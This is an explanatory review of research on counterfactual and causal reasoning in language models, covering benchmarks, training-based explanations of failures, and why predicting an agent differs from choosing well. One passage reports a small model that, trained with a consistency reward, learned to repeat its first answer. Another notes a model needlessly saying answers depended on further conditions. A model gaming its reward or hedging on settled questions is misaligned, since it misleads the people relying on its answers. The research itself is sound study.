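In their example, the cause is being divisible by 3 and the effect is being divisible by 6. If the numbers divisible by neither had been divisible by 3, the even ones would also have been divisible by 6. Half of them are even, so PS is 0.5. The researchers calculated a PS of 0.505 from GPT-4's answers. GPT-3.5 made almost no mistakes when asked directly whether numbers were divisible by 6, but it was wrong more than a quarter of the time when the question was counterfactual. Here too, the model didn't have to infer any hidden facts, because whether a number is even is plain from the number itself.

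Newer models do not always score higher, and they can make different errors. On a set of counterfactual questions in *CausalT5k* (2026), GPT-5.2 was right 59.5% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 71.5%. GPT-5.2's most common error, in 15% of cases, was to say that the answer depended on further conditions when the question gave enough information to settle it. GPT-3.5 did this in only 3% of cases, but in 27.5% it added causes that were not in the scenario. GPT-5.2's caution would help on questions as ambiguous as some of those above.

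### Long answers to open questions

The counterfactual questions people ask are usually open-ended, such as what the world would be like if smartphones had never caught on, and several quite different answers could be good. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench, a test made up of such questions. They collected 611 candidates from sources such as the *xkcd What If* site, Quora and a forum for alternate history, and kept 220. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 concern both.

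With no single right answer to compare against, the researchers scored the explanations, using GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their process metric looks at separate causal links. GPT-5.4 divides the response into individual claims and draws an arrow wherever it presents one claim as the cause, condition or result of another. It then decides, for each of these arrows, whether the text explicitly supports the link:

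process score = supported causal links ÷ all causal links

The rubric metric looks at the response as a whole. Each question has its own list of criteria, such as staying with the premise, explaining the main mechanisms, respecting known constraints and admitting uncertainty. GPT-5.4 gives a mark from 1 to 10 on each:

rubric score = total marks ÷ (10 × number of criteria)

The final score is the average of the two, expressed as a percentage.

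| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

All six models had higher process scores on science and technology than on history and society. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 72.77 and 57.38. Physical laws limit what can follow from a change in a way that political history does not, so each link may be easier to state firmly.

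The researchers also classified the faults in weak responses (those with a final score below 60). Premise drift occurs when a response departs from the supposition, for instance by returning to real-world facts. A causal gap is an unsupported link or a missing step between a change and its supposed result. In a fragmented chain, the links do not connect the premise continuously to the later consequences. A response can have more than one fault.

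| Fault | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | The other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise drift | 14.5% | 30.3% | 35.5 to 38.8% |
| Causal gap | 49.3% | 60.6% | 59.9 to 70.3% |
| Fragmented chain | 42.0% | 41.3% | 37.0 to 55.3% |
| Missing mechanism | 18.8% | 34.9% | 29.7 to 57.2% |
| Failure to meet the question's criteria | 15.9% | 27.5% | 41.3 to 54.5% |

These percentages cover only each model's weak responses, so GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise in fewer than 14.5% of all its responses unless its better ones drifted just as often. Even among its weak responses, this was one of the rarer faults. Causal gaps were the most common fault for every model, which fits the trouble with working out consequences seen in the shorter tests. But the researchers assigned the fault labels partly from the scores, and a low process score already means that many links lack support.

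### Reading a score of 64.62

The judge is under strict instructions to reject a causal link unless the text makes it explicit, to choose the lower mark when in doubt, and to keep the average at 7 or below if the response misses one major part of the rubric. GPT-5.5's final score of 64.62 therefore does not mean that it got about two-thirds of the answers right.

Some of the criteria also cover things that are not in the question. In the paper's worked example, the question is what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. The response argues that the military effect would have been modest and the social effect much larger, and the judge gives it 5 out of 10. It gets its lowest mark, 3, for not explaining how the armed forces could have come to accept women. In Pearl's procedure, the reasoner sets the variable to its new value and ignores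 what would have caused the change. A historian might reasonably want that explanation, because whatever changed attitudes before 1941 would have changed other things too. But the model was not given the rubric, and its prompt told it only to answer "carefully and directly".

The process metric checks whether the text supports a link, not whether the link is true. A response could claim that banning smartphones would have made the winters colder, give a false mechanism for every step, and get full marks on this half of the score. The rubric half penalises factual errors, but only those the judge notices. The process half also takes marks off a sound argument that leaves an obvious step unstated.

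GPT-5.4 might be biased when judging another OpenAI model, so Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The ranking stayed the same, and final scores moved by 0.63 points on average. Claude Sonnet 5 even scored GPT-5.5 slightly higher than GPT-5.4 had, and Claude Opus 4.7 slightly lower. The automatic scores also agreed fairly well with human scores, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the human judges. These checks make the ranking more credible. We still don't know what score a knowledgeable person would get, because nobody gave the questions to people.

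Responses could not exceed 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. That is ample for the response itself, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter responses changed its score by less than a point. But if the limit also covered hidden reasoning, a reasoning model would have had little room to think before writing. Prompts that set out a method for causal reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score by only 1.35 and 2.63 points, far less than such prompts helped GPT-4o on CounterBench.

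WhatIfBench may also measure general ability more than anything specific to counterfactuals. The six models rank in nearly the same order on it as on a general index of model intelligence. The rank correlation is 0.94, compared with 0.37 for CounterBench, though neither figure is precise with only six models. Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 40.80, only 24 points below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score of 64.62 is the best among these six, but models released since then may score higher, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which Clarke and colleagues tested on CLadder.

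## How training could cause the failures

Three features of training could each produce these failures. The training text may contain too few counterfactuals to learn from. Next-token prediction may favour familiar answers over the ones that follow from an unusual premise. Post-training may teach models to reject false statements in a prompt, including those offered only for the sake of argument. Researchers have looked for evidence of all three, mostly in small models whose training they can inspect or control.

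### Outcomes that nobody records

A patient takes a drug and recovers. Nobody can observe whether the same patient would have recovered without it. Statisticians call the results with and without the drug potential outcomes and write them Y(1) and Y(0). If T is the treatment the patient received, we observe Y(T) and never Y(1 − T).

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, apply this idea to language models. They describe a question as a pair, Q = (T, Z). T is 0 for an ordinary question and 1 for a question with a counterfactual premise, while Z is everything else in the question. "Is 6 divisible by 2?" has T = 0, and the same question after "Suppose 6 is a prime number" has T = 1. A model that reasons well has to know the answer Y(T = t, Z = z) for both values of t. But on this account its training data come only from

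P(Y | T = 0, Z)

so it never sees examples of the answers it needs when T = 1.

The word "only" is too strong, because people also write about things that did not happen, in novels, history books, accident reports and proofs by contradiction. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) gives the example of Alice in Wonderland, who eats a cake after working out that she can get into the garden whether it makes her larger or smaller. The comparison with medicine also fails, because anyone can write down an answer to the question about 6, whereas nobody can observe the patient's other outcome. We can also sometimes work out an outcome that nobody has observed. For example, we calculated what the field with 3 sacks of fertiliser would have yielded with 5, using an equation that we could have learned from other fields.

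A more plausible version of the argument is that text contains plenty of counterfactual questions but few answers that anyone could check. A historian's claim that a war would have ended sooner without some treaty shows the model how people answer such questions, but it may be wrong. Even the question about 6 has no obvious answer, because the definition of a prime implies "no", the fact that 6 is 2 × 3 implies "yes", and the question doesn't specify which to give up. A scarcity of examples would also explain why the small transformers in Yamin and colleagues' invented world learned to handle false premises once their original training included many of them.

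### Changing a question and changing it back

Because checked answers are scarce, Lin and colleagues designed a test that does not need them, called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, invents a change to it and answers the changed question. It then invents a second change that undoes the first, and answers again. The score is

DCC(T, Z) = 1 if the first and last answers match, and 0 otherwise

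In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's Phi-4 model correctly answered that 25 were OLED. It then changed the problem so that a promotion sold 5 more smart TVs within the same total, which left 20 OLED TVs. When it removed the promotion, it got 25 again, so it passed the test.

Phi-4 failed on a problem about a child's toys, where the original answer was 14 bouncy balls out of 62 toys. It raised the total to 70 and correctly got 22. To undo this change, it put the total back to 62 but also removed two stuffed animals, which gave 16. Phi-4 answered all three versions correctly, but it wrote the last one wrong. A low score can therefore reflect trouble with restoring the original question as well as trouble with reasoning from a premise.

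A model can also pass with bad answers, because the score compares only the first and last ones. In a problem about Randolph's age, a small Llama model first claimed that 55 was at least 63 and answered 55, when the correct answer was 0. It then said that the answer to its changed question could not be determined, failed to undo the change, and repeated 55, so it passed. Lin and colleagues had deliberately trained this model for longer than usual with consistency as the reward, and they present this as a case of a model learning to repeat its first answer. They recommend stopping such training early or hiding the first answer from the model at the last step.

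The study covered six open-weight models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On ordinary school word problems, most models were more often accurate than consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. On short Python functions the pattern was generally reversed, and on competition mathematics accuracy and consistency were both low.

Consistency was more useful as a filter. The researchers sampled responses until the first and last answers agreed, which took 3.97 attempts on average. This improved results on school problems that had an extra condition or an irrelevant detail. The Qwen models were an exception on the problems with irrelevant details, because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual way of reasoning. They improved when the researchers removed the examples. On code with a counterfactual change, the filter helped the Llama models and hurt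 the others.

A filter can only select from answers that a model already produces some of the time. So where the filter helped, the models already had some ability to reason under a changed condition, despite the supposed gap in their training data. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the counterfactual steps, because the comparison models gave one response per question and the filtered models had several chances. Taking the most common of four ordinary answers might also have helped.

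### The pull of familiar text

Next-token prediction trains a model to favour whatever usually comes next. If a premise moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model may still answer as if the tower were in Paris, because it has learned from many sentences that put it there. If this tendency causes the failures, they should be more common when the usual answer appears more often in the training data.

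McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression means next-token prediction) that models would do better when the correct output was likely text, even on tasks where a fixed procedure determines the answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed lists of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

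They also expected common tasks to be easier than equally complex rare ones. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, which has no such use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

One of GPT-4's errors suggests how likelihood affects its answers. GPT-4 was asked to decode a message by moving each letter back 12 places in the alphabet, a much rarer cipher online than the 13-place version. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who miscounted would probably get some letters wrong, whereas GPT-4 wrote a fluent sentence that had little to do with the code. It seems to have produced likely text where it failed to follow the procedure.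 In the same way, a model could give a stock answer instead of a counterfactual one whenever it cannot reliably work out what the premise implies.

Reasoning models weaken this effect. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, almost as often as from the first letters, whereas earlier models had shown a gap between the two tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. A gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having the model sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Even where accuracy was equal, o1-preview sometimes used far more tokens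 on the rare version of a task. This would be expected if the model has a general procedure but needs more work to apply it in unfamiliar cases.

### Does a common fact resist a premise?

Ciphers are only indirect evidence about contextual override because they do not involve false premises. In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested override more directly with prompts that, for instance, stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. Models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that appeared more often in the training data.

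Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Seventeen showed a clear effect of frequency, but the effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. The researchers suggest that models trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, so frequency no longer makes a difference. Qwen3's developers report training it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the Pythia models, most of which showed the effect. Another possible explanation is that the study's word counts, taken from general web, news and encyclopedia text, do not match Qwen3's training data.

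Wording had a much larger effect than frequency. Replacing the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (and likewise for other countries) could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by as much as 95 percentage points. The memorised answer is also hard to call a failure, because the prompt gives London as the capital with no instruction to suppose it, and a model that answers "Warsaw" may be correcting a mistake.

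New definitions avoid this difficulty, since a speaker can give a word any meaning they like. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) redefined 150 familiar Mandarin nouns, for example making the word for "programmer" mean "apple", and had nine models translate sentences containing them into English. Overall, the models used the new meaning 75% of the time.

| Condition | New meaning used |
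|---|---|
| Common Mandarin word | 70.9% |
| Moderately common word | 75.3% |
| Rare word | 79.0% |
| Sentence suits the old meaning | 64.3% |
| Sentence suits the new meaning | 85.9% |

Models used the new meaning more often for rare words than for common ones, as the frequency account predicts. After adjusting for other factors, the odds were 2.12 times as high for rare words. But the raw rates differed by 8 percentage points, while the sentence around the word made a difference of more than 21 points.

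Many of the errors in this study were the opposite kind. When one version of the prompt told the models to use what they knew about Mandarin and ignore any new rule, they still used the new meaning about 60% of the time. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.5 better at obeying this instruction, but it made two Qwen3 models use the new meanings almost always. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a similar tendency to follow the prompt. Given a single passage and no reminder of the stored fact, four of five models followed the passage at least 94% of the time, even when they were highly certain of the fact it contradicted.

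The two larger studies also differ on the effect of model size. In one, bigger models tended to keep the memorised capital more often, but within each family that Wu, Court and Elsner tested, the bigger model used the new definition more often. Perhaps bigger models are better at distinguishing a false claim from a stipulation. If so, size should help with counterfactual premises, which are also stipulations, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

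The frequency of a fact in the training data can explain why a model gives that fact instead of the counterfactual answer. It explains much less about failures on the fictitious Wikipedia texts, where models rarely gave the original answers, or about long explanations with missing causal links.

### Training that rewards the memorised answer

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that it makes models better at using information in the prompt, but only at first.

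Researchers tuned three models, Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B, on common instruction datasets and tested them repeatedly during training. Some tests used passages about invented world events or altered biographies of real people. Others asked for an unusual ending to a famous saying, such as "heavy" in place of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". On one dataset, the share of questions Llama 2 answered from the prompt rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after that share began to fall.

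Goyal and colleagues then looked for the examples responsible. About 5% of one dataset mentioned countries or capitals. The model still came to rely more on memorised capitals when these examples were removed, so it was not just learning those facts better. Keeping only the examples that came with a passage or other input did not help either. But when the researchers also removed the quarter of these examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the input, the model's reliance on the prompt barely fell.

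The removed examples contain information that the model already has. Suppose a passage is about Emmy, who loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument she played. The model needs the passage because it has no stored information about Emmy. If the passage is about Einstein, the model can answer from memory. Early in tuning, the model does badly on questions like the one about Emmy, so they cause most of the changes to its weights, and it learns to use the passage. Once it can answer them, most of the remaining changes come from questions like the one about Einstein. Relying on memory improves those answers a little further, so the model relies less on the passage.

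Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified transformer with one layer. Let p(c) be the probability of the answer in the passage and p(a) the probability of the memorised answer, and define

M = p(c) / (p(c) + p(a))

Under their assumptions, M rises after the first training step and falls after the second.

Under this explanation, training on true passages about well-known subjects is enough to cause the failures, even if no example shows the model correcting a user. This differs from the idea that developers train models to resist falsehoods. The obvious remedy is to add false passages. With one added for every ten original examples, the model followed altered biographies more often but did no better on the famous sayings. Its accuracy on an ordinary reading test, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%.

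Another possible cause is the format of the conversation. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that tuned models became worse at using information from the user when the prompt included the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Few examples in the three datasets it examined depended on information from the user, so models may have learned to give the user's turn too little weight. Adding a special token to the examples that did depend on that information improved performance when the prompt included the same token.

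### A change of habit or a lost ability?

Comparing models before and after tuning helps to show whether they lose the ability to override a stored fact. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for three small models. Their prompts stated a false claim either in a single sentence, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, or in a short passage, such as a description of his NBA career. The table gives the share of prompts where the model's answer followed the false claim.

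| Model | Sentence, before tuning | Sentence, after tuning | Passage, before tuning | Passage, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models rejected most of the bare sentences but followed nearly all the passages, so they could still override their stored knowledge. Pandere and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens in a transformer. They identified the heads that favoured the prompt and those that favoured memory, and found largely the same ones before and after tuning. Switching off the five most important prompt-favouring heads made the untuned models follow the false sentence less often, by 31 to 83 percentage points. Tuning seems mainly to have changed how strongly such heads influence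 the answer.

Post-training does not always make models rely more on stored facts, at least at the sizes Fouilhé and colleagues tested. They found that it made Qwen3 models give memorised answers less often, by 12.7 points on average. Among Mistral's Ministral 3 models, the standard instruction-tuned versions gave memorised answers 20.9 points more often than the base models, while the reasoning versions gave them 5 points less often.

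These experiments also do not directly test the failures they might explain. Rejecting an unsupported claim that Messi plays basketball is sensible. The claim becomes a counterfactual premise only if the prompt says something like "Suppose that Messi played basketball", and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of adding those words. If tuned models distinguish suppositions from assertions, a habit of correcting errors should do little harm to counterfactual reasoning. If they do not, examples that make the distinction clear might be enough to fix the problem.

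### Learning counterfactuals by prediction

None of this shows that a network trained to predict text cannot learn to reason about counterfactuals. Pearl has argued that such networks remain on the lowest level of his ladder, association, because they only fit patterns in passively received data. Butkus and Kriegeskorte reply that such data can still describe interventions, just as a reader can learn about an experiment without carrying it out.

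They tested this with a small artificial language about systems of four variables. Each variable depends on a constant, some random noise and the variables before it:

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ, summing over all i less than j

Here U is the noise, and each w is −1, 0 or 1. Each system has ten of these weights, which are separate from the network's own weights, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems. Each system has an arbitrary four-letter name.

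The transformer learned by ordinary next-token prediction from text containing two kinds of string. The first gave a system's name, any interventions (variables set from outside), and a noisy sample of the resulting values. The second gave some observed values, any interventions, and the correct counterfactual answers. For 1,000 systems, the text included only the first kind.

The model then answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average. Its error on the other systems was almost the same, 0.017. It had never seen any answers for the 1,000 systems, so it could not have memorised them. It must have learned how each system worked from the samples, then applied a method of answering it had learned from other systems.

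Butkus and Kriegeskorte also trained simple classifiers to read each w from the network's internal activity after it had processed a system's name. Midway through the network, the classifiers identified one of the ten w's almost perfectly and the others 45 to 77% of the time, where chance was 33%. In another example, they altered the activity so that the classifier read one w as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers changed to match those of the altered system, which is good evidence that it was using this information rather than just storing it.

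The result is consistent with the mathematics behind Pearl's ladder, under which data about interventions are not always enough to answer counterfactual questions. They are enough in this experiment because every system has the same simple form, which the network could learn from correct counterfactual answers about 58,049 other systems. The experiment does refute the stronger claim that training a network to predict rules out counterfactual reasoning.

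*CausalNTP* (2026) identifies a more specific difficulty, the order in which text mentions causes and effects. Natural text often puts an effect before its cause, as in "the road was closed because a tree had fallen". In the paper's simplified setting, ordinary next-token prediction did not reliably learn to predict effects from their causes when the order of the variables differed between training and use. The paper proposes changing the training objective so that the model's predictions when causes come first become targets for its predictions when they do not.

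### Variety in the training data

Miller and colleagues, whose small transformers learned to answer questions like the one about the field, also studied what made them succeed. Their networks had to infer the relevant equation from examples in the prompt, and the researchers varied how many different settings of the equation came up in training. They measured this variety with the effective support size,

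Ess(θ) = exp(H(θ))

where θ stands for the hidden settings and H for their entropy, a measure of how evenly spread they are. Eight equally common settings give a value of 8, while eight settings of which one is nearly universal give a value close to 1. Greater variety led to smaller errors, including on test questions that drew the settings from a different distribution.

The design of the network also mattered. Older types of network that work without attention learned the task, though with larger errors than the standard transformer. But transformers without their attention layers did no better than guessing the average, and transformers with the same number of attention heads did better when these were spread over more layers. The researchers link this to a result they proved about the task. If an outcome is y = T(f(x), u), and we can always recover the hidden u from y and f(x), then the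 counterfactual outcome depends only on f(x), f(x′) and y, where x′ is the new value of x. A network can therefore copy the observed y from the prompt and adjust it. It never has to calculate u, but it must have learned the form of the relationship to make the right adjustment. If soil quality multiplied the harvest, for example, so that y = 2x × u, the field that gave 7 tonnes with 3 sacks would have given 7 × 10/6, or about 11.7, with 5, whereas the earlier equation, which added u, gave 11.

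In a harder version, the networks saw one noisy history of predator and prey numbers and had to produce the whole history that would have followed from different starting numbers. In one case, the observed number of prey ranged from 0 to 2.6, and the transformer correctly predicted that it would have stayed between 1.05 and 1.15 from the different starting numbers. An older type of network without attention had the lowest error on this version, though the differences were small.

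### From invented systems to ordinary text

The finding about variety may not apply to large language models, even though their training text covers almost every subject. The experiments varied only the settings of one kind of equation. Text about wars, illnesses and businesses describes many kinds of system, each with its own causes, and may contain few examples of any one of them.

The artificial data were also unusually informative. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's strings marked every intervention with a special token and gave exact counterfactual answers. Miller and colleagues assumed that no hidden factor influenced both the cause and the effect. In ordinary text, readers can't tell from "the farmer used 5 sacks" whether the farmer chose the amount because of the soil, and nobody reports what 3 sacks would have done.

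Computer code is probably the closest match to these strings in ordinary training data, since its rules are explicit and anyone can rerun a program with a different input. Even on code, Vashishtha and colleagues found that the accuracy of leading models fell by 25 to 40% when they had to infer a hidden value. Training on such problems helped, but the trained models still often miscalculated on programs with loops, and more examples of counterfactuals might not prevent those mistakes.

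## Why predicting an agent differs from choosing well

Suppose a network learns from the records of farms like those in the fertiliser example. When a new record begins with 5 sacks, it should predict 12 tonnes, because that much fertiliser suggests good soil. Now suppose the network runs a farm by writing the records itself. If it writes "5 sacks", its choice is no evidence of good soil, so the best prediction is 10 tonnes, but a network that predicts as it did in training will still predict 12.

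The simplest way to turn a language model into an agent is to have it predict what a capable person would do next, and then do that. Even a perfect predictor can choose badly when we use it this way, because it may misjudge what its own choices are evidence for, or rate a move as if somebody else would make the later moves. Next-token training can also fail to produce an accurate predictor, at least on some tasks that require looking ahead.

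### Treating a guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reduces the farm problem to two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

When the model only predicts an expert's choice and its result, its predictions are as good as they can be. It assigns each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert chooses, and afterwards it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random. Its choice looks the same as an expert's choice in the records, so it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2.

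Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action, and o what happens next. If an expert who knew θ took the action, the correct way to update is

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that we then scale the results so that they add up to 1. If the model took the action without knowing θ, the action is an intervention, and the correct update is

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

Predicting an agent differs from choosing well in the factor p(a | θ), the probability that an expert would take action a if hypothesis θ were true. A model that keeps this factor for its own actions treats them as evidence for facts it never observed. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting errors auto-suggestive delusions.

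They also simulated a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imperfect expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Before the pull, the probability that lever 3 was the best was 20%. The loss should lower it to about 8%:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13

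If the model counts its own pull as an expert's, the probability rises to 33%:

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

When a model fails to treat its past actions as interventions, a losing pull makes it more confident in the lever. In one simulated run, lever 1 was the best, but a model with this fault pulled lever 3 on 19 of its 20 turns and won five times. Two of the three runs with the fault settled on a bad lever. In all three runs without it, the model was mostly pulling lever 1 by the end.

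*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always makes a profit. A model is trained on the trades and profits but not the trader's information. It learns that buying and selling are equally common and that a profit always follows. When it chooses trades itself, it loses about half the time but still predicts a profit after every trade.

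For a language model, the hidden facts are whatever the writers of the training text knew but did not write down. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Because people who name a paper's author have usually checked, the most likely continuation treats the guess as true. A wrong guess early in a chain of thought could affect later steps in the same way. Neither group measured how often this happens in language models, and Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the prompt reveals most of what the writers knew.

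More records of the same kind would not solve the problem. The trader would still have bought before a rise every time, and a larger model would only learn that pattern more exactly. According to Ortega and colleagues, the problem would remain even if the records contained every possible sequence of actions and results. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, make the same point about agents that operate business software. If payment always comes before shipment in the logs, payment may authorise shipment, or a hidden factor may trigger both. They show that a world model fitted only to such logs can be wrong about the effects of interventions, and that more logs of the same kind may never correct the error.

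Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires an expert present during training. The model acts, and at each step the expert, who knows θ, shows the right action. The model learns to predict the expert's action, but its own action is the one added to the history, so it also learns how much evidence its past actions provide about θ. Recorded demonstrations can't teach this because they don't include the expert's responses to choices the expert never made. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recorded demonstrations as an open problem.

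### The three-card game

A model can also choose badly because it misjudges its own future play. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Their example is a game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so the best policy is to pick a diamond every time. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time whatever the other cards are. If the first card is a diamond and either later card is a heart, the player loses.

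A model learns from records of games in which players pick every card at random. Each record begins with whether the player won. To get the model to play well, we start a new record with "won" and let it predict the cards.

| First card | Share of all games | Chance of winning | Wins, as a share of all games | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| Heart | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

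Only a third of the winners began with a diamond, so the model, which predicts the winners perfectly, also begins with one only a third of the time. Beginning with a diamond is the better choice, so the model chooses worse the other two thirds of the time.

When the model begins with a diamond, it then picks two more, because every winner who began with a diamond did so. It therefore wins 100% of the games it starts with a diamond, compared with 25% for the random players. Its first choice would make sense if it were going to pick the other cards at random. Overall it wins 2/3 of its games, which is better than the random players' 3/8, but it could win every game by always starting with a diamond.

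This matters for planning because the model is less likely to start a plan the more good moves in a row the plan needs. Suppose winning with diamonds took ten in a row. Only 1 random player in 1,024 would win that way, while 1 in 4 would start with a heart and win. The model would start with a diamond in 1 game out of 257, even though it would play the other nine cards perfectly after that.

Adding more games by random players would only confirm the figure of 1/3. Records that marked some players as experts would help, because the model could then predict an expert's first card. Douglas and colleagues therefore expect the problem to occur on tasks where nothing in the prompt can identify competent players. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why language models need careful prompts to perform well.

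### Retraining on the model's own wins

Douglas and colleagues study the remedy of letting the model play and then training it on the games it wins. In the three-card game, the model starts with a diamond in 1/3 of its games and wins all of them. It starts with a heart in the other 2/3 and wins half of those, which is also 1/3 of all games. Half of its wins therefore start with a diamond, so after retraining it starts with a diamond half the time. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

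| Training | Games that start with a diamond | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| On random players' games | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Then on its own wins, once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy in any game with a limited number of situations, moves and rounds and a single win-or-lose result at the end. If there is only one decision to make, the probability of action a after k rounds of retraining is proportional to

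π₀(a) × p(win | a)ᵏ

where π₀(a) is how often the original players chose a. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better action, so worse actions gradually disappear. If there are several decisions, the later ones improve independently of the earlier ones, which then adjust to the better play that follows them. In the three-card game, the last two cards are right from the start, so the odds of beginning with a diamond simply double each time, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1.

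The proof assumes that the model learns its data perfectly and that the original players tried each action at least some of the time. If an action's probability starts at zero, it stays at zero.

Douglas and colleagues also ran two small experiments with transformers. The first tested auto-suggestive delusions with a padlock that had 15 two-way switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game. The other five changed, and only the experts in the training data knew them. The model learned that the lock opens once an expert has set the last switches, so it also expected the lock to open after its own guesses.

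The researchers then trained the model on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The gap between the predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. But the model opened the lock 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.3% before, so retraining improved its predictions much more than its play. Most of its skill came from the expert games, since a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

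The other experiment used noughts and crosses. The model learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played to win against an opponent who moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of training on its own games, and to 0.83 after a second. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there. The measure of incoherence didn't decline steadily. This is consistent with the proof, which establishes a decline only in the long run, but it means the experiment can't show that better coherence caused the better scores.

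### A path with one hard step

A different argument is that next-token training can fail to produce a good predictor at all. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes this from the more familiar complaint that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token will make at least one mistake in about 87% of 200-token answers, but it might still have learned a good plan, and a separate check could catch its mistakes.

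They are concerned with teacher forcing, the standard method of next-token training. As the network learns to predict each token of an answer, it receives the correct earlier tokens as input, even if it would have got them wrong.

They tested it on star graphs, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the network must write out the path between them. This is a small example:

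- Links: 2→7, 5→1, 9→4, 8→2, 1→9, 5→8
- Start and goal: 5 and 7
- Answer: 5, 8, 2, 7

Most people would find the answer by tracing the links back from 7 to 2, then 8, then 5. Only the step out of 5 involves a choice, because every later point has at most one link onwards.

Teacher forcing lets the network avoid tracing anything. When it learns to predict the 2, its input already includes the 8, so it can look up the link that begins with 8. It can find the 7 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's face.

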